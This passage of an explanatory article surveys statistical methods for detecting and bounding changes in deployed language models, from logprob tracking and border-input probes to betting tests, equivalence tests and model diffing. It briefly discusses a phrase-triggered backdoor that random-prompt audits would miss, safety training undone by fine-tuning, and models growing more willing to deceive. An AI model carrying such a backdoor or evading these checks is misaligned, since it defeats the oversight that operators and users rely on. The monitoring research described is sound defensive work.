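The formula can't be summed over all possible answers. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the standard alternative, which is to sample answers from P, score each one under both models, and average log P(y|x) − log Q(y|x). This Monte Carlo estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot and can even be negative, although the true divergence never is. In the near-synonym example, the divergence for a 50-token answer is 0.5 nats, but an estimate from a single answer would be negative about 34% of the time.

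Amini and colleagues reduce the variation by using the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which the models have already computed, rather than only those of the token drawn, as the simple estimate does. At each position, they calculate the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, then add up the results. In the example, each token adds 0.01 to their estimate, whereas it adds either −0.13 or +0.15 to the simple one, depending on the draw. They prove that their estimate is also right on average and never varies more than the simple one. Another common correction keeps the estimate from going negative, but its variance was unbounded in some of their tests.

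Either way, both models have to score the same text. This is easy with both sets of weights, but hard for a shop that rents its model. The shop can save the old assistant's answers with their log probabilities, but it also needs the new assistant to score those answers. An interface may report probabilities only for text the model has just written. To average over the new assistant's answers instead, the shop would need the old model, which the AI company may have withdrawn. The term-by-term comparison also requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

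### What a KL distance predicts

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, argued for KL as a distance from a baseline when most developers judged compressed models by accuracy alone. On seven tasks, they compared 16-bit models with copies compressed by six methods that store numbers less precisely. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they call flips. On the MMLU exam questions, KL and flips ranked the compressed models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.981.

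Although there are more ways to be wrong than right, the gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less confident when they are wrong. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's most probable option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose the original had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. The copy would get 3 of those wrong and change about 5 of the 40 wrong answers. With four options per question, at least a third of those 5 would become correct. Accuracy would fall by about a point, although 8% of the answers had changed.

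Dutta and colleagues describe flips as only a warning, and their evidence that open-ended answers became worse is mixed. GPT-4 graded the models' answers in 80 two-part conversations. Its average grade fell from 7.43 for the original Llama 2 70B to 7.02 for the 4-bit copy, but rose from 6.52 to 6.81 for the 13B model.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares original models with 802 compressed or disturbed copies on the same texts and measures the share of positions where the most probable token differs. This share grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, so a copy with a hundredth of the divergence still differs at about a tenth as many positions. This happens because a small disturbance moves the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of its size.

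The multiplier varies about fourfold between models and kinds of text. At 0.01 nats per token, between about 1% and 6% of the top tokens change. One reason is that KL is an average, and the same average can come from many small differences or a few large ones. An average of 0.01 over 100 tokens could come from a divergence of 0.01 at every token, which gives many of them some chance of changing, or from a divergence of 1 at a single token, in which case at most one can change. Total variation, averaged over tokens, avoids most of this problem. The share of changed tokens was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, though this failed on computer code for two models. Among pairs of compressed copies measured on different models and texts, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL from its baseline in 11% of cases, and the lower total variation in 1%.

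Total variation is not necessarily better than KL for every purpose. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. It compared models trained to imitate example answers with models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. At the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less and had a smaller KL from the original model. The KL predicted the loss of old skills even though it was measured only on prompts from the new task.

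| Distance from the original model | Share of the variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL, original to trained | 96% |
| KL, trained to original | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Best measure of change in the weights | 58% |

These figures come from a small network that classified images of digits and clothes. Training that network to imitate examples chosen to keep KL as low as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distance matters more than the training method. For a language model with 3 billion parameters, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, a correlation of 0.52 across its models and tasks, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. A large KL on one task is therefore a reason to test the model on other tasks, but it does not measure how much performance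 the model has lost on them.

### One letter in, one token out

Almost any prompt can reveal a change in a model's weights, so an outsider who only wants to know whether the model has changed may need just one, and doesn't need to estimate a divergence over whole answers. The logprob tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x" and requests a single token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These log probabilities differ slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature zero, so the method averages them over repeated requests.

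Suppose three candidate tokens have average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before an update and −0.56, −1.10 and −3.20 after it. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20, and the test statistic is their average, 0.12. A permutation test then shuffles the requests between the two periods to check whether 0.12 is more than the usual variation. If a token is missing from a returned list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

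Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare methods on small changes. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by training it for 1 to 512 steps with one conversation per step, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table reports the AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The cost is for sending each method's prompts once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

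| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price, since the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. It is both much cheaper and much more accurate than Model Equality Testing. In the tests that removed weights, logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with a thousandth of the weights gone, while Model Equality Testing needed about half gone. Using prompts longer than "x" improved the AUC by only about 0.01. All the methods were less able to detect LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on to the weights, because a single step of it changed one model about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training.

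Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, over more than four months. They reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Fireworks had nine changes across its 14 monitored endpoints, and OpenAI had none across its 19. The changes are only suspected because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

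The method's main limitation is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

### Prompts on the border

B3IT, a second method from Chauvin and colleagues, is nearly as sensitive but needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts for which the top two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, which they call border inputs.

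A model gives every token a score before temperature is applied, and the gap between two tokens' scores determines how much more likely one is than the other. If only two tokens matter and the gap is g, the higher-scoring token has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)) at temperature T. Suppose a tiny update widens the gap by 0.05. The table shows the higher-scoring token's probability before and after the update, for a pair that started tied and a pair that started with a gap of 1.

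| Temperature | Tied tokens | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 51.2% | 73.1% → 74.1% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 62.2% | 99.995% → 99.997% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 99.3% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, the change barely affects the model's output on either prompt. At temperature 0.01, the model chooses between two tokens about equally often on the tied prompt before the change, and almost always produces the same one afterward. On the other prompt, it produces the same token before and after.

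Chauvin and colleagues derive this from a signal-to-noise ratio. For two tokens, with a leader of probability p and a gap that moves by a small amount δ, its square for each answer is

(δ / T)² × p(1 − p)

Lowering the temperature makes the first factor grow. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at ¼, so the ratio grows without limit. If they aren't tied, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as p approaches 1, and the ratio falls to zero.

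Computers round token scores, which makes exact ties much more common than they would otherwise be. In the models Felicio studied, the two leading tokens tied exactly at about 1% of positions in a typical case. Small variations between requests can then change which token the model picks, even at temperature zero.

This makes border inputs easy to find without seeing any probabilities. B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The search misses some, because a prompt with two tied tokens gives the same one all three times a quarter of the time. B3IT then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline. Later checks send five border inputs three times each and average the total variation distance from the baseline. If the model hasn't changed, one tied prompt can still easily give three identical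 answers and look changed, but all five would do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next-best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, had an AUC of 0.61, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change to detect was a single step of ordinary training.

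Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, with up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint. They found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model, so an operator has to search again after a major update.

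In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirms one of these in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters.

### Asking a reseller to pick a number

Redirected requests are a particular worry for customers of relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it charges for. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), Miao, Huang and colleagues test for this with five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models asked to choose at random have strong favorites, which differ from model to model.

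The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted source, usually the model's maker, then 50 to each from the relay. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often the two sources chose each option, counting an answer in the wrong format as an option too. The Cauchy combination test then merges the five p-values so that one strong result can dominate. If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, whereas averaging would give 0.4.

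Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. The mean p-value was between about 0.001 and 0.0001 for most pairs, and at least 0.5 when the relay served the model it claimed to. The hardest substitution to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, had a mean p-value of about 0.005. For four models they examined more closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

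The same answers can help identify the substitute model. In simulations that drew from the stored answers, picking the candidate that best explained the relay's answers identified the substitute 98% of the time with five answers per prompt and 99.9% with ten. When the relay swapped the model for only half of its requests, the estimate of that share was typically off by 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt. These simulations assume that the models behave exactly as they did when the auditor collected the reference answers, so results on live services will probably be worse.

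All the substitutes were different models, a much larger change than a training step or a rounded copy, so the results don't show whether the test could detect the small changes in TinyChange. The test does react strongly to settings. When Miao and colleagues kept DeepSeek Flash but told it, for example, to answer in lowercase, the test rejected it in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5, though, passed at least 69% of its audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. A customer who accuses a relay of fraud based on this test could be wrong, since the relay may only have added a line to the prompt.

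### Easy to detect does not mean large

Logprob tracking and B3IT can detect a single training step on one conversation, which is about the smallest change anyone could deliberately make to a model. No customer of the shop would notice it. The methods can detect such a small change because detection depends on the size of the change relative to the measurement noise, and they remove nearly all of that noise.

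The size of the alarm is also a poor guide to the size of the change. At temperature zero, if a border input used to produce two tokens equally often and the model now always picks the same one, the total variation distance is 0.5, whether the gap between them moved by 0.05 or by 5. The logprob statistic does grow with the size of the change, but only the change in the reply to "x". An update that made the assistant rude about broken kettles might move that reply no more than a harmless one would. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably just a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens, since the tokens were spelled differently afterwards but their probabilities stayed the same.

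The test can also miss a real change in behavior. For example, a provider could make the model end its answers sooner without affecting the first token, and the test would not detect it. Chauvin and colleagues think such changes are rare.

An alarm of this kind is a reason to run a fuller evaluation, and Chauvin and colleagues recommend using logprob tracking this way. The operator can send the probe set again, compare the behavior scores and read some of the answers. Most operators can't afford to do that every few hours. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own monitoring found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so an operator with one endpoint would need the fuller evaluation about once a year.

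## How can a system be watched over time, and how much change should be tolerated?

The shop's operator could run a small evaluation every week instead of a full one every few hours. Each week, the operator would send the probe set, score the answers for rudeness and compare the scores with the baseline's. If each comparison uses a test at the 5% level, an unchanged assistant has a 95% chance of passing it. The chance of passing 52 independent tests is 0.95⁵², or 7%, so the operator has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

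The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, giving each a threshold of about 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%, but if the original weekly test would detect a certain change 80% of the time, the stricter one would detect it only 31% of the time. This method also treats every week separately, so ten slightly suspicious weeks in a row would not raise an alarm.

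Adding each week's answers to the earlier ones and retesting the whole collection doesn't solve the problem, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Richter and colleagues tried this on three unchanged models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, repeating it after every 25 answers, up to 4,000. For two of the models it raised a false alarm in 2 of 24 runs, or 8.3%, and for the third in none. These runs are too few to show how fast the error grows, but in theory an operator who keeps testing this way will eventually get a false alarm.

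### Testing by betting

Another method lets the operator check as often as they like. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces it to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the gambler's wealth grows large, the null hypothesis is probably false.

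Suppose the operator sends each prompt to both the old and the new assistant and notes which reply is ruder. For each pair of replies, the gambler bets 40% of their wealth that the new assistant's is ruder. Winning multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and losing multiplies it by 0.6. If the assistant hasn't changed, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain anything. But if the new assistant writes the ruder reply in 70% of pairs, the wealth typically grows by about 9% per pair.

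The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20. In the example, the wealth reaches 20 after about 36 pairs. If the answers come in batches and each batch multiplies the wealth by 1.35, the wealth is 14.9 after nine batches and 20.1 after ten.

The operator can check the wealth at any time because of Ville's inequality (1939). Suppose many gamblers start with 1, bet on an unchanged assistant, and stop as soon as they have 20. Every bet is fair, so no rule for when to stop can raise their average wealth above 1. If a share p of them reach 20, they contribute 20p to that average, so p can't exceed 5%. This limit covers the whole time the monitor runs, however often the operator looks.

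A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process, and its expected value never exceeds 1 if the null hypothesis holds. The gambler may use earlier results to change the stake or bet on something else, but has to place each bet before seeing the answers it concerns. The stake can also be too large. A gambler who staked 80% in the example would lose about 7% of their wealth per pair, even though they won 70% of the bets.

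E-processes allow an operator to stop at any time, but *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that they often lose substantial power when the maximum number of observations is fixed in advance. An operator who plans to collect 1,000 answers and analyze them once should use an ordinary fixed-sample test.

### How a CUSUM chart differs

Factories have long used another tool for the same purpose, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let z be this week's rudeness minus the baseline average, in standard errors. The chart starts at zero, and each week

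new value = the larger of 0 and (old value + z − k)

Here k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often 0.5. The chart raises an alarm when its value reaches a threshold, often 5. Five weeks at 1.5 standard errors above the baseline would trigger an alarm, though no single week would be significant alone. A second chart detects decreases.

With these settings, the two charts together raise a false alarm about once every 465 weeks on average, compared with once every 20 weeks for a weekly test at the 5% level. The charts take about 10 weeks to detect a lasting shift of one standard error. These figures hold only if the operator knows the baseline average exactly. If the operator's estimate is off by half a standard error, false alarms come about every 38 weeks.

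An e-process limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM chart limits only how often false alarms happen. But the chart detects a late change faster, because its value never falls below zero and so can't drift further and further from the alarm threshold during a long period without change. An e-process can keep shrinking. For example, the gambler with the 40% stake would typically have only about 0.001 left after 80 pairs from an unchanged assistant. If the assistant then became ruder, the gambler would need about 120 more pairs to reach 20, instead of the 36 needed if it had been ruder from the start.

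Gamblers who lower their stakes after losing avoid much of this loss. The operator can also reset the wealth to 1 every month, but each restart brings a new false-alarm risk of up to 5%, which compounds to as much as 46% over a year. Betting also works for a single system, and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses it to monitor the errors of a deployed model.

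### Betting on behavior scores

Richter and colleagues built a betting test for behavior scores. The test has a tolerance, ε, so it should raise an alarm only if the behavior has changed by more than the auditor has decided to accept.

They compare the two models' behavior distributions, meaning the distributions of their scores on randomly drawn prompts. To measure the distance between two such distributions, they use a function φ that turns each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than ½:

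distance = the largest possible value of (average of φ(old score) − average of φ(new score))

"Largest possible" means over all the functions that a certain kind of small neural network can compute. They call this the neural net distance. The same network places the bets. For each prompt, the test multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

Suppose the network has learned to give 0.2 to mild answers and −0.2 to toxic ones. If the old model's answer is mild and the new one's is toxic, the top line is 1.4. If the old model's is toxic and the new one's is mild, it is 0.6, and if both are mild, it is 1. After each batch, the network trains on all the answers so far and then bets on the next batch, so it never bets on answers it has already trained on.

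Dividing by e^ε creates the tolerance. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the whole factor averages at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies. For a tolerance of 0.0038, the gambler has to gain about 0.38% per prompt to break even.

### The toxicity experiments

In the first experiments, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero. They took three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and undid their safety training by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten versions of each model along the way. The models continued prompts from a public collection that tends to elicit toxic text. Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored each continuation by estimating the share of readers who would find it toxic.

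With up to 2,000 answers from each model, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer answers for versions farther from the original. When it compared each of the three original models with itself, it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. When it compared each of the ten altered versions of Llama 3 with itself, nine never produced a false alarm in 24 runs. The tenth did so in 8% of runs, which is about what chance would produce in one of ten models.

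They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and all five versions became more toxic. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was farther from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions every time. As the tolerance approached a version's estimated distance from the original, the detection rate fell, as it should.

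For one version, the test raised 3 alarms in 24 runs at two settings where the tolerance was larger than the estimated distance. At a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of three or more false alarms in 24 runs is about 12%. The alarms may also have been correct, because the method tends to underestimate the distance.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't be expected to find isolated changes. Suppose a hidden backdoor makes the model abusive only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the phrase, there is a 67% chance that none of 4,000 random prompts will, and then no statistical test of the answers could reveal the backdoor.

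### Tolerance from a harmless change

To choose a tolerance, Richter and colleagues measured how far behavior moves after a change that an auditor would presumably accept.

| Change | Behavior | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with different sampling settings | Toxicity | 0.0038 |
| Llama 3 8B with worked examples in the prompt | Translation | 0.0072 |
| Llama 3 70B with worked examples in the prompt | Translation | 0.0604 |
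| Version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse less | Toxicity | 0.076 |

In the last row, making the model less likely to refuse shifted its toxicity scores 20 times as far as changing the sampling settings did.

This is a sensible way to give an abstract number some meaning, but it depends on which change the auditor calls harmless. The new sampling settings raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, allowed answers of 250 tokens instead of 100, and narrowed the set of tokens the model could draw from. Richter and colleagues chose them to be realistic yet different enough to change the model's behavior somewhat. Raising the temperature to 1.2 is a large change for a customer-support assistant, and a smaller increase would have produced a stricter tolerance.

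The translation experiments show how much can depend on this choice. They used BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation. Worked examples raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 0.168 to 0.177, giving a tolerance of 0.0072. Aya-23 8B, a model built for many languages, averaged 0.297, and the test detected the difference between it and Llama 3 after 100 answers in nearly all of 32 runs.

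With the larger models, worked examples raised Llama 3 70B's average from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance was eight times as large. Aya-23 35B averaged 0.123, which means the "harmless" change of adding examples moved the scores almost as far as replacing the model did. The test found no significant difference between Aya-23 35B and Llama 3 70B without examples in any of ten runs, although Aya's average was 55% higher.

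The distances also depend on how the auditor estimates them. For the more heavily altered models, the estimate kept rising until Richter and colleagues had used their whole collection of prompts, so they tied it to the batch size and the maximum number of answers in the test. Another auditor can reuse the tolerance of 0.0038 only with the same network and a similar amount of data.

### No difference found is not sameness

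The result for the two larger models doesn't show that they translate alike, even within the tolerance. The test's starting assumption is that the difference is small, and 600 answers did not provide enough evidence to reject it. To show that two systems are similar, the auditor has to start by assuming that the difference exceeds the tolerance, then find enough evidence to reject that.

| Type of test | Assumption at the start | What a rejection supports |
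|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-sample test | The systems are the same | They differ |
| Test with a tolerance | They differ by at most the tolerance | They differ by more |
| Equivalence test | They differ by at least a margin | They differ by less |

An auditor who runs an equivalence test with too little data cannot conclude that the systems are similar, which is the safer mistake after an update. The test's margin is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate.

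For a single rate or average, the usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one for whether the difference is above the lower end of the margin and one for whether it is below the upper end. At the 5% level, both tests pass if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

Suppose the shop's operator will accept a change of up to 2 percentage points in the share of conversations that the assistant passes to staff. The old and new assistants make different decisions on 14% of the prompts, and the new one passes conversations to staff 1 point more often overall. With 1,000 prompts, the 90% interval for this difference runs from −0.9 to 2.9 points. The operator can't conclude that the assistants are equivalent, and an ordinary test wouldn't find a difference either. With 10,000 prompts and the same rates, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the operator can conclude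 that the assistants differ and that the difference is within the 2-point limit.

Companies that release compressed models often claim equivalence without such a test. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance or the individual results a reader would need to check the claim. Singh calls the claims unsupported, without saying they are false.

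Singh also calculated how many questions such a claim needs. If the original and compressed models differ in correctness on a share d of the questions, the formula for a margin m is

n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m )²

On the MMLU exam questions, d was typically 0.14, so a margin of 2 points needs 2,164 questions. Singh intended this to give an 80% chance of success if the models are equally accurate, but the true chance is about 60% because the formula allows for missing the margin on one side only. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the number to about 3,000. With either value, halving the margin quadruples the number of questions. A real difference between the models also raises the number needed, since the interval then has to fit into a smaller gap.

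### Equivalence of whole distributions

A rate can stay the same while other features of the answers change. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) therefore tests whether the square-root form of the MMD between two distributions is below a margin.

One version of their test assumes that the estimated MMD is normally distributed around its true value. This is a poor approximation when the true value is close to zero, so auditors who use a small margin can declare equivalence too often. This is a serious weakness because auditors will choose a small margin when they want to show that two systems are nearly the same.

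The other version relies on the fact that MMD obeys the triangle inequality, like distances on a map:

true MMD ≤ measured MMD + sampling error of the old answers + sampling error of the new answers

The test estimates the two errors by bootstrapping, recomputing them many times with random weights on the answers. Suppose the measured MMD is 0.10 and the errors add up to more than 0.12 only 5% of the time. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the true MMD is at most 0.22, and can declare equivalence for a margin of 0.25. With a quarter as many answers, the errors would be about twice as large, the bound would be at least 0.34, and the auditor could not declare equivalence.

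The guarantee for both versions holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely many observations. Liu and Gandy tested them by mixing images of handwritten 3s into a collection of handwritten 1s. The normal version declared equivalence too often. The bootstrap version kept to the intended error rate but has less power. They did not test either version on text.

### Combining the two ideas

An operator may want to stop collecting labels once it is clear whether an update is better, worse or about the same. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use four betting tests for this. A prompt counts as 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. For a tolerance of 2 points, there is one test for each of four hypotheses: that the average is above 2 points, below 2, above −2 or below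 −2.

If the first test succeeds, the update improved the model. If the last succeeds, the update made it worse. If both middle tests succeed, the change is negligible. A wrong verdict requires at least one of two particular tests to succeed by mistake, so each test's alarm threshold is 2/α instead of 1/α, or 40 instead of 20 at the 5% level. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at most 5%, no matter when the operator stops.

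An LLM judge first predicts the outcome for every prompt, and people label only some of them. Labeling mostly the prompts with uncertain predictions works badly with betting. When a label contradicts a confident prediction on a prompt that people rarely check, the correction has to be very large, so the gambler must keep every bet small in case that happens, even if it never does. Zhou and colleagues instead checked each prompt at least in proportion to how wrong the judge could be about it. In simulations and on two question-answering datasets, this required fewer labels than other methods.

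### Choosing the margin

All of these tests need a margin, and statistics alone can't determine it. Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest margin at which the test has, for example, an 80% chance of declaring two identical systems equivalent. This ensures that the test is usable, but it makes the margin depend on how many answers the auditor collects. An auditor who collects a quarter as many answers gets a margin about twice as wide, and can then declare two systems equivalent when an auditor with more answers would tell them apart.

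*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the narrowest one that the data support. In the example of conversations passed to staff, that would be 2.9 points with 1,000 prompts and 1.6 points with 10,000. Readers still need to decide on their own tolerance to compare with these numbers.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known noise floor. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used a margin of 5 percentage points because the gap between its better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48 points. In *PRISM* (2026), a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were known. All five comparisons fell within it, but the paper acknowledges that nobody had independently shown that a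 7-point difference is negligible.

A measurement's noise floor is a reasonable lower limit for the margin of tolerated change, since smaller differences can't be measured reliably. But it is a poor guide to harm. If an assistant gives one customer in a hundred the wrong return period, the resulting shift in embedding distance may be well within the noise.

The shop's operator can start from the cost of errors instead. Suppose the assistant answers 20,000 questions about returns a year, and each wrong return period costs the shop $15. An increase of one percentage point in the error rate then costs $3,000 a year. If the operator would accept a loss of $1,500 a year, the margin is half a percentage point. The operator would welcome fewer errors, so only the upper limit matters, which makes this a *non-inferiority* test. If the two assistants differ in correctness on 1% of prompts but have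 the same overall error rate, about 2,500 prompts give an 80% chance of passing the test.

The operator should do this separately for each behavior, because a shop may tolerate more change in tone than in return periods. The test by Richter and colleagues allows only one overall tolerance when it covers several behaviors, so they suggest running a separate test for each behavior and dividing the 5% among the tests.

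### What companies and regulators accept

AI companies compare new models with their predecessors in system cards, which describe the tests done before a release. Anthropic's 2026 cards make these comparisons mostly in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, the risk from the model acting against human intentions, as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as performing "comparably to or better than" Opus 4.8 on the safety of its actions as an agent. The result for Mythos 5.1 depended on the baseline, since Anthropic reported "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with Opus 5 but an improvement over Mythos 5.

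None of these statements comes with a margin that would define "comparable" or "slight". Nor does a regression necessarily stop a release. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to Anthropic, changes to the system prompt of its Claude app largely dealt with this, and it was working on a fix in training for later models. That may have been a reasonable decision, but a company that buys the model without that system prompt doesn't get the fix. (Comparing each release only with the previous one also allows small changes to add up.)

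The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out when a company may treat a new model as no more dangerous than an old one. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. That part concerns "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

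The company first needs a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment, or one that was already on the market when the chapter came out, provided the company knows it well and has no good reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
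- On quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A model with this status doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. The company still has to write a safety report that justifies the status. But if the model has the status for every risk, the company doesn't have to send regulators the updated report otherwise required every six months for its most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents either. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus and the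 smaller models Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may be able to rely on that work for Sonnet.

In statistical terms, this is a non-inferiority test without a numerical threshold. The Code calls for companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so a noisy benchmark should make the status harder to get. But it doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, or how small an increase must be to count as negligible. Drug regulators do set numerical limits. For a generic drug, the 90% confidence interval for its absorption relative to the original usually has to lie between 80% and 125%.

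The Code's benchmark condition also covers only capabilities, so a model that had become more willing to deceive people, without becoming more capable, could meet it. The third condition includes tendencies, but it covers only *known* differences and sets no threshold for them. Companies must also update their safety report if a model's tendencies change "materially", and they must do so before releasing a deliberate change. The Code gives no figure for how much change is material.

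## How can one find out what changed, and not only how much?

Setting a separate tolerance for each behavior only works for behaviors the operator has thought of. The shop's operator may be measuring rudeness and return periods while the new assistant has started to recommend other shops. A drift score might rise, but the operator couldn't learn why from the score alone. Model diffing is a way to find such differences and describe them in statements the operator can test, such as "the new assistant recommends other shops more often".

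### Asking a language model to list the differences

The obvious way to find differences is to read pairs of answers side by side, and a language model can do this for thousands of pairs. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential system that does this to find "vibes", scales such as "formal to friendly" on which two answers can differ. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes scales. Two other language models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each scale.

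VibeCheck drops a scale if the two judges barely agree or if neither model consistently scores higher on it. A simple classifier then uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote which answer. In the next round, VibeCheck looks for new scales in the pairs that the classifier got wrong.

Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on real users' questions. The ten best scales identified the model 80% of the time, compared with 72% for ten common scales that GPT-4o had listed in advance. Llama was friendlier and funnier, and commented less on ethics. In another test, they used only math problems that both GPT-4o and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model had solved, so the answers did not differ in accuracy. Five scales still identified the model 97% of the time, mainly because Llama used more headings and explained too much.

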